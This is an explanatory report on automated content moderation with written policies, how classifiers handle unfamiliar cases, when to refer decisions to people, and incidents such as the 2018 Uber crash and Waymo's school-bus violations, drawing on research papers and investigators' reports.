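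Definitions and exceptions now specify much of what models previously learned from labels. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and four to six short examples that fall close to the boundary, on both sides of it. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends specifying which rule wins when two conflict. It also suggests adding a way to send cases that remain ambiguous to human review.

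### Training on contradictory policies

Language models learn a lot from ordinary text about what people find offensive, so when a policy matches common opinion, a model can classify most posts correctly without using the policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training a model so that this shortcut fails.

Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post appears under several policies with different labels. For example, one hate speech policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A mildly insulting post would violate the first policy but not the second.

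This works because ignoring the policy raises the loss. Suppose half of the policies forbid a particular post. A model that ignores the policy has to give the post the same score every time. The best such score is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore favours models whose verdicts depend on the policy's text.

The researchers covered seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each area, they wrote a moderate policy and four others ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made small changes to each policy, such as removing one protected group from a list, to train the model to respond to details.

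The method needs precise policies. If a policy says only "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", its labels will mostly follow the labellers' general sense of what is offensive. The model has already learned much of that from other text, so it can match the labels without using the policy. If the policy instead defines violence and lists the groups it protects, general opinion predicts the labels poorly, especially when the list is unusual. After training, the model likewise has only its learned associations to settle any question the policy leaves open.

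To find unclear wording, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. They used a moderation tool built on GPT-4 to label the same posts under both versions. People examined the posts that received different labels, corrected the labels and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

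F1 is a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 drops sharply when either precision or recall is low. On harassment, OpenAI's GPT-4o had 100% precision but found only 17% of the violations, so its F1 was about 0.3.

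CoPE, the resulting model, has 9 billion parameters and can run on a single consumer graphics card. On posts and policies that were not in its training data, it scored 0.91 for hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. It scored lower for harassment, at 0.73, and the researchers could not tell whether the labels or the subject caused the difference. On Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, both models scored 0.84.

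The Ethos result is useful because most of the other test labels came from the same process as the training labels. In that process, people reviewed only the posts on which the two wordings gave different answers. If the GPT-4 tool made the same mistake under both wordings, the wrong label stayed, and the agreement could make it appear reliable.

The policies used to train CoPE also left out some of the hardest judgments, including anything that depended on whether a claim was true or what a writer intended. That would rule out the forum's exception for people who quote a threat "in order to report or condemn it". The researchers tested the model only on English text.

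### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and that take a policy and a piece of content, then write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy.

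| Model | Correct on all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% |

The scores are low partly because a single wrong verdict makes the whole answer count as wrong. Still, extra training in applying policies raised the two downloadable models' scores by 14 and 11.5 percentage points, and the smaller one slightly outscored the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI trained the original Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments, so its ability to apply new policies came partly from human labels.

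OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better, and the model can be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. For some subjects, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner will check against the policy. Violations that those classifiers miss never reach Safety Reasoner.

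The model's written reasoning can help staff find out why a verdict was wrong, but it isn't reliable. OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

### Do models follow the policy they receive?

High accuracy under a conventional policy does not show that a model used the policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The models were about as accurate without the researchers' standard definition of safety as with it.

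The researchers then changed the definition. One version classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for help with self-harm. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the models' verdicts should have changed, but on average only about 5% did.

To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the new definitions, the researchers kept the definitions but removed all mention of safety, and asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The models then followed the changes more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. Much of the problem therefore came from what the models had already learned to associate with safety. Newer models have since replaced some of the tested ones, including GPT-5.2, and may do better, but the experiment gives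 developers a reason to choose neutral names for their categories.

Another test is to delete a rule. If a post breaks only rule 7, a model that follows the policy should find the post acceptable once rule 7 is gone. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, removed only the violated rules and counted how often the verdict changed to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

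Small changes in presentation can also shift the balance between false alarms and missed violations. In one of the tests in *Safety-Flag* (2026), Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26% of acceptable items and missed 6% of violations. When the researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", it wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46%. The effect resembles an unintended increase in the threshold for flagging. On another set of items, rewording the policy cut Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms from 97% to 49% but made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B. These are small, older models, so the effects may differ in size on current ones.

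Longer policies are also harder to apply because their rules interact. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a policy, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts defined in its text.

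The first figure, 54.0%, is less alarming than it looks because the policies average roughly 20 rules. A model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. A platform that only has to decide whether to remove a post also does not need the complete list. But the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% matters because ordinary policies depend heavily on exceptions.

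### Instructions and examples on Bluesky

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on real posts from Bluesky, a social network with publicly accessible data. They assembled four sets of 1,000 posts, called ModerationBench. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. The table compares Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and people, with Google's Gemini 3.5, which received the fullest version of the policy.

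| Set of posts | Harmful, according to the researchers | Bluesky's F1 | Gemini 3.5's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Already moderated by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Similar to moderated posts, but left alone | 34.6% | 0 | 0.83 |
| From verified organisations | 0% | not applicable | not applicable |

The researchers judged 34.6% of the posts in the third set harmful, although Bluesky had left them all up without a label. They chose posts resembling ones Bluesky had moderated, so this figure is not its overall miss rate. Bluesky's F1 on this set is 0 because the set contains only posts it hadn't flagged.

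On random posts, everything Bluesky flagged was harmful, but it found only 12% of the harmful posts. Gemini found 67%, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Gemini's F1 score was nearly three times as high, but F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so a platform that particularly wants to avoid wrongful removals might not consider Gemini that much better. The random set contained only about 27 harmful posts, so the scores are imprecise.

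When the models received only short descriptions of the categories, 242 words in all, they flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules for each category roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Much of the added text set out what each category covers and excludes, as in the example of the three posts. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' instructions, so the researchers took these rules from Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels.

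But longer policies don't always work better. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens work best. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. To fit the recommended length, somebody would have to split such a policy or decide which qualifications to drop.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with examples, giving a model ten past Bluesky decisions for each category and ten safe posts. On random posts, Gemini scored 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with written instructions, a difference that one or two posts could produce. Typical examples of each category worked best. Examples chosen for their similarity to the new post worked much worse, because the models then flagged too many posts, often as "rude".

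Examples are slower and more expensive to use than a written policy because the model has to process all of their text and images each time. Gemma 4, an open model, handled about 10 posts a minute with examples and 49 with the full written policy. For Gemini, examples made the test 2.7 times as expensive.

Training on one fixed set of labels can make a model worse at following another policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on random posts with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model Meta built it from, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

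### Can a machine write the policy too?

A model that can apply a policy might also be able to write one. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a one-sentence description of a subject, searches the web, extracts possible rules and organises them into a document. The researchers tested it on advertisements that a company had to check against its own policy. For each of four subjects, they replaced only the relevant section of the policy, then had GPT-4o classify the ads.

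| Section on the subject | Average F1 | F1 for financial claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| One sentence | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Machine-drafted | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Written by experts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The drafted sections helped much more than a single sentence, but the experts' sections worked best overall. Financial claims account for nearly two thirds of the remaining gap. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the company's own compliance language and disclaimers, which a web search is unlikely to find.

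The experts' rules also tend to be more precise. One bans images of well-known people who died in the last six months. The closest machine-drafted rule says that exploitative ads may use a dead celebrity's image for financial gain, but doesn't specify how recent the death must be or what counts as exploitation. In a separate test on harmful text, the system turned a newspaper article about sex offenders into a rule that sexual messages often contain fewer words such as "I" and "me", which would be an absurd reason to remove someone's post.

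The comparison favours the experts in one respect, because they wrote the company policy that the correct answers depend on. A higher F1 shows that a text better predicts the company's decisions, whether or not those decisions are wise. Predicting them is what matters for this purpose, because only the company can decide questions such as how long an advertiser should wait after a celebrity's death, even if common practice can be found on the web.

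### Changing policy by changing past decisions

Courts often decide a new case by comparing it with earlier ones. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea in CaseLaw, a system developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. CaseLaw stores decided cases in a library, and staff change the policy by editing the decisions.

When a post arrives, a model called NoteCap extracts its main claim, its topic and the phrases that might make it harmful. Other software converts this description into a list of numbers and finds the 16 cases in the library with the most similar lists. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The system gives the post the label with the most votes. If no case is similar enough, the system refers the post to a person.

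To test CaseLaw, 20 expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, using four levels of risk. A policy change that added exceptions then altered the labels of 10,000 posts. After staff updated the library, CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A conventionally trained model's scores fell from about 77% to 65% on both measures.

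A general model that received the policy as text but no examples did much worse, averaging about 50% on both measures before the change and 46% after it. On Bluesky, though, written instructions had done as well as examples. This difference could be because Xiaohongshu's moderators had to separate four levels of often implicit hostility, which may be hard to put into words, and because CaseLaw could draw on 40,000 cases, while the Bluesky models saw about a hundred examples.

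Lu and colleagues call CaseLaw "training-free" because staff can change its policy without retraining a model, but it still needs labels. The policy change affected 20% of the posts, so if the changes were evenly spread, about 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels. NoteCap also required 100,000 annotated posts, although developers can reuse it after each policy change. The library's labels can be wrong or out of date like any others, and a group of nearly identical cases with the same mistake can outvote the correct ones.

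### What people still have to label

Chakrabarti and colleagues describe their approach as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task. This is largely true of training once the model exists, since staff can write a new policy without collecting thousands of examples. Ahmed and colleagues went further and trained a system to detect misleading advertisements without any real examples of them. One model described each ad and the page it linked to, another altered the descriptions so that the two conflicted, and a third learned to judge them. The system detected misleading ads almost exactly as well as a version trained on all the data.

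But the researchers knew this only because specialists had corrected the labels of about 2,000 test advertisements. Changing a policy makes old test labels obsolete, just as it does old training labels. A forum can add an exception in a minute, but people have to judge some posts under the new text to learn whether the model applies it correctly.

Estimating recall for rare violations can take a lot of work. If 2.7% of posts are harmful, as in the random Bluesky set, annotators have to judge about 3,700 random posts to find 100 harmful ones. Even then, an estimated recall of 67% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Reviewing only the posts the model flagged would be quicker, but would reveal none of the violations it missed.

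People also have to decide cases where the policy supports more than one answer. Majumdar and colleagues looked at posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had classified differently, and two of the researchers independently chose the better decision. Their agreement was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For example, one model labelled a vulgar insult to Christ and the reader "intolerance", and the other labelled it "rude". One researcher accepted both labels, and the other preferred "intolerance".

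More precise wording could settle that case, but somebody would have to choose it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also involves deliberation, appeals and interpreting a community's values, and that language models judge by past language instead of how people in that community speak now. A platform can partly address this by giving the model updated definitions and having people hear appeals. For instance, if users successfully appeal the removal of jokes about referees, staff can add an exception for such jokes. They would then need to decide how the model should tell a joke from a threat, and label some new posts to check that it does.

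## Cases the system was not built for

A forum's software has to do something with each joke about referees, even if nobody labelled such posts, wrote a rule for them or mentioned them in the policy. Until staff add an exception, how it treats these jokes depends on choices that people made earlier, usually with other cases in mind.

### Why a new thing gets an old label

A classifier with no category for horses has to call a horse a "cat" or a "dog", and it may do so with high confidence, partly because of how it calculates probabilities. Such a model typically computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

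probability of "dog" = e^(dog score) / (e^(dog score) + e^(cat score))

If a classifier with only the labels "dog" and "cat" gives a horse a raw score of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 0.98. If the scores are −2 and −6, which might mean that the horse looks little like either animal, the probability is still 0.98, because only the difference between the scores counts. This is the probability that the animal is a dog, assuming that it is either a dog or a cat.

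Confidence can even rise as things become less like the training examples. Suppose a simple model relies on the length of the animal's snout, s, in centimetres, and training has produced this function:

probability of "dog" = 1 / (1 + e^(6 − s))

The classifier gives a dog with a 10 cm snout a 0.98 probability of being a dog. It gives a horse with a 40 cm snout a probability that rounds to 1, which is higher than almost any real dog gets. The training examples had snouts of perhaps 2 to 15 cm, so the loss never penalised absurd answers at 40 cm. Image classifiers use far more features, but they also return an answer for inputs unlike any they were trained on.

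Developers can add a category called "other", but then they need examples of it, and no set of examples can cover everything that is neither a cat nor a dog. A model that learned "other" from horses and cars may still classify a fox as a dog. Someone also has to decide what the system should do with inputs it labels "other".

### What designers can prepare

The simplest precaution is to restrict where the system runs. In 2018, Uber was testing cars in Arizona that could drive themselves only on routes its staff had already mapped. The company also limited them to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Engineers call such limits the operational design domain. They keep the car off unfamiliar roads, but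 people can still walk onto the roads it uses.

Designers can also try to detect unfamiliar input, for example by measuring how closely it resembles stored examples. Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw does this, and refers a post that is not similar enough to any past case. People have to set the threshold, which is difficult when new cases are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 photographs show something new, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the ordinary ones. It will flag 2,088 photographs, of which 1,998 are ordinary. Staff who tire of the false alarms may loosen the threshold, and the detector will then miss more new cases. The measure of similarity can also be wrong. If it depends mostly on fur and four legs, it will rate a horse as familiar even if no stored example shows one.

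Once the software has flagged a case, it needs a default action. A photo app can leave a picture unlabelled without much harm. For a self-driving car, the obvious default is to stop, but stopping can be dangerous. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Waymo employs people to help its cars remotely, but a police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way.

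Companies sometimes respond to a bad mistake by withdrawing the category. In 2015, Google Photos labelled photographs of Black people "gorillas", and Google blocked the label. The block is a policy placed on top of a model that still makes the underlying mistake. It is quick and reliably prevents that particular insult, but it also stops the app from finding real gorillas.

The patch lasted for years. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes a New York Times test with 44 images, in which the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's photo app had the same problem with most primates, according to a copy of the Times article in the AI Incident Database.

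It is unclear whether the block is still in place. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* puts its duration at nearly a decade but describes no new test. The product has also changed. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that users can now choose between a search based on Google's Gemini models and the classic one. Google still blocks some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found in August that neither version returned results for "cannabis", even where the drug is legal.

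### When to refer a case to a person

Referral costs money and time, so designers need to decide which cases are worth it. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and a referral cost c, and suppose for now that the person is always right. If the model's confidence in its likeliest answer is p, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so deciding automatically has an expected cost of 1 − p. That is no more than the cost of referral when

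p ≥ 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example of a task with two categories, with c = 0.2. The software answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise gives no answer.

If human reviewers make mistakes at a rate h, the expected loss from referring a case is c + h, and the cut-off becomes 1 − c − h. With c at 0.05 and h at 0.08, the expected loss is 0.13 and the cut-off is 0.87. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the general principle that a system should refer a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least the loss from referring it.

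| Model's confidence | Expected cost of deciding | If reviewers are always right (referral costs 0.05) | If reviewers are wrong 8% of the time (referral costs 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | decide | decide |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | refer | decide |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | refer | refer |

A less reliable reviewer should therefore see fewer cases. The cut-off should depend on the reviewer's error rate on referred cases, which are likely to be harder than average. A reviewer who is wrong about 8% of all posts might be wrong about 30% of the referred ones. The cut-off would then be 0.65, and most referrals made under the 0.87 rule would do more harm than good.

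The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. That is a little too strict, since the software only needs to put each case on the correct side of the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.87, estimating a true probability of 0.96 as 0.88 doesn't change the decision. But large errors matter, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed poorly when the probabilities were significantly wrong.

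Cases the system was not built for are likely to produce such errors. The horse's score of 0.98 for "dog" is above the cut-off of 0.87, so no person will see it. Suppose a group of unfamiliar cases all score 0.95, but the model is right about only 70% of them. The software decides them all at an average cost of 0.30 each, when referring them would have cost 0.13 each. It still refers difficult familiar cases, such as a blurred photograph of a small dog, so the referral system can appear to be working well.

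### Uber, 2018: a pedestrian with no predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An employee was in the driver's seat, but the software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did from the car's records.

The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and any goal the designers had assigned to its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, but the software could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians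 and could measure their movement.

Whenever an object's category changed, the software discarded its previous positions. The woman's category changed repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two paths above |
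| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the collision and tracked her until it happened. But the software never classified her as one, and each time it changed her category, it discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before the collision, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

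The software then held off braking for one second, as it was designed to do whenever avoiding a collision required hard braking. Uber's engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over, but the software did not alert her during that second. Afterward, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

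The effect of the one-second delay depends on the other limits in the design. The recorded speeds indicate that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph even without the delay. An accurate prediction a few seconds earlier would have made far more difference than removing the delay.

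The last safeguard was the employee, but her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for most of the final six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In a simulation by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

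The pedestrian's crossing was predictable, unlike the unexpected events on the road that people often cite as a reason why driving needs general intelligence. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its employees to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. Its engineers later made the software keep an object's history when its category changed, added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians anywhere, and removed the delay. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

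### Waymo, 2026: a question with a wrong answer

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and folds out its stop signs to load or unload children. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to recognise these buses. In the Austin case, the system already had a category for school buses and the car stopped correctly, but it then sent a request for help to a person.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus travelling west stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction, on a road with no central divider, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to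 it.

The car sent a prompt to Waymo's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before a reply arrived, another vehicle passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the car's right. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them not Waymo's, and nobody was hit.

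Waiting would have been the right action, so referral made the outcome worse here. Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad, which does not suit a stopped school bus. If driving past a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, a car should proceed only if the probability that the bus is loading is below 1/101, or about 1%.

An answer from a fallible person may not bring the probability that low. Suppose the car's cameras put it at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the probability is

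(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

A second, independent "No" would reduce it to 2.4%, still too high to proceed. These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not explained what the agent could see or how Waymo's software combined the reply with its own sensor data. But the calculation shows that designers have to decide how much weight to give a person's answer, and that software that treats the answer as certain can override good evidence from the car.

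Waymo had already had trouble with school buses for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Designers had given the car two sensible instructions, to stay stopped for school buses and to avoid obstructing them, and the second sometimes overrode the first.

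Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district told the regulator that five more incidents had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

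The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator, Topka (2025) mentions 19 documented incidents and asks whether Waymo had complied. Waymo had not; in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "respectfully declined to stop operating". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars, and asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating.

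Waymo defends its cars by saying they are safer than human drivers. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Its chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026), said the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that their performance around buses is "superior to human drivers".

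The pedestrian figure covers driving in general, so it doesn't establish how the cars behave around buses. The absence of collisions is reassuring but weak evidence, because most illegal passes hurt nobody, whoever is driving. The five other vehicles that passed the bus in January show that human drivers break this law too, but investigators noticed that incident because a Waymo car was involved. A fair test would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus when they encounter one on similar roads. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, an outside expert who examined the Austin cases said Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them.

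The problem continued after January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another case on 25 March 2026. In November, the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citation since March. That suggests improvement, although an illegal pass may not lead to a citation.

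The November fix may have worked as intended despite the later incidents. It changed which instruction took priority, but a wrong answer from a remote agent could send a car past a bus even with the priorities in the right order. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause of the January incident, and its account may change.

### Whether people catch a system's mistakes

Referral and human supervision are useful only if people notice when the software is wrong. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested this outside the laboratory. Since August 2016, call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which reports to investigate. If the predicted risk of foster care placement was high enough, the screen marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. For some time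 the fault fed wrong inputs to the model, so some of the scores shown were too high or too low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the mark. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an understated score and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those with an understated score, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

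These results are encouraging but limited. Workers still investigated most of the cases wrongly marked mandatory, and outside the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high. The wrong scores were often only slightly off. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the model should have displayed, so the study tested whether workers noticed a computer fault. The intended score could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety.

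De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. Tax records similarly revealed faulty travel data in the British benefit checks. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. Workers trained after the tool arrived might rely on it more, but the study could not test this.

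Reviewers in several recent experiments did worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. Because correct advice was much more common, their overrides introduced more than twice as many errors as they removed. Their final answers were right at most 64% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the advice. Richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the advice but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

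These participants had an error rate of at least 0.36. Under the referral rule, even if their time had cost nothing, consulting them would have made sense only when the model's confidence was below 0.64, assuming they were no worse on such cases.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and was mostly wrong. When people saw the model's suggestions, they adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the incorrect ones. Seeing the suggestions raised their accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully improve it on questions the model had answered incorrectly, where they most needed to disagree.

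People do not always defer too much to AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The second figure rose above 10% when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed the kind of court case a plaintiff can win when the defendant fails to respond. They caught most of the AI assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by accepting its wrong advice.

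These tasks differ too much for a single estimate of how often people catch errors. Reviewing one case at a time is easier than watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its human supervisor less effective.

Designers can measure reviewers' error rates by slipping in cases with known answers, especially hard ones. They can also question reviewers without showing them the machine's answer. In the experiment with low-confidence questions, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's suggestions did not show the same over-reliance. Hiding the machine's answer removes one source of error but not the others. Waymo's prompt, as the NTSB quotes it, was a narrow factual question that suggested no answer,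 and the agent still got it wrong.

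## How one human mistake is repeated in many decisions

The remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus affected one Waymo car on one occasion. Other systems store a person's judgment and apply it to every matching case. Suppose users post 1,000 copies of a harmless image, and reviewers wrongly find a violation in 2% of harmless images. A platform could have a different reviewer judge each copy, or have one reviewer judge the image and let software apply that verdict to every copy.

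| | A separate judgment for each copy | One stored judgment for all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong removals | 20 | 20 |
| Usual outcome | between 11 and 29 wrong removals | none |
| Chance of no wrong removals | about 1 in 600 million | 98% |
| Chance of 1,000 wrong removals | practically zero | 2% |

Storing the judgment leaves the average number of wrong removals at 20, but the errors come in rare, large clusters. Each user's risk of losing a post is 2% either way. The effect on public debate differs, because 20 scattered removals leave 980 copies of the image in circulation, while a wrong stored judgment removes every copy.

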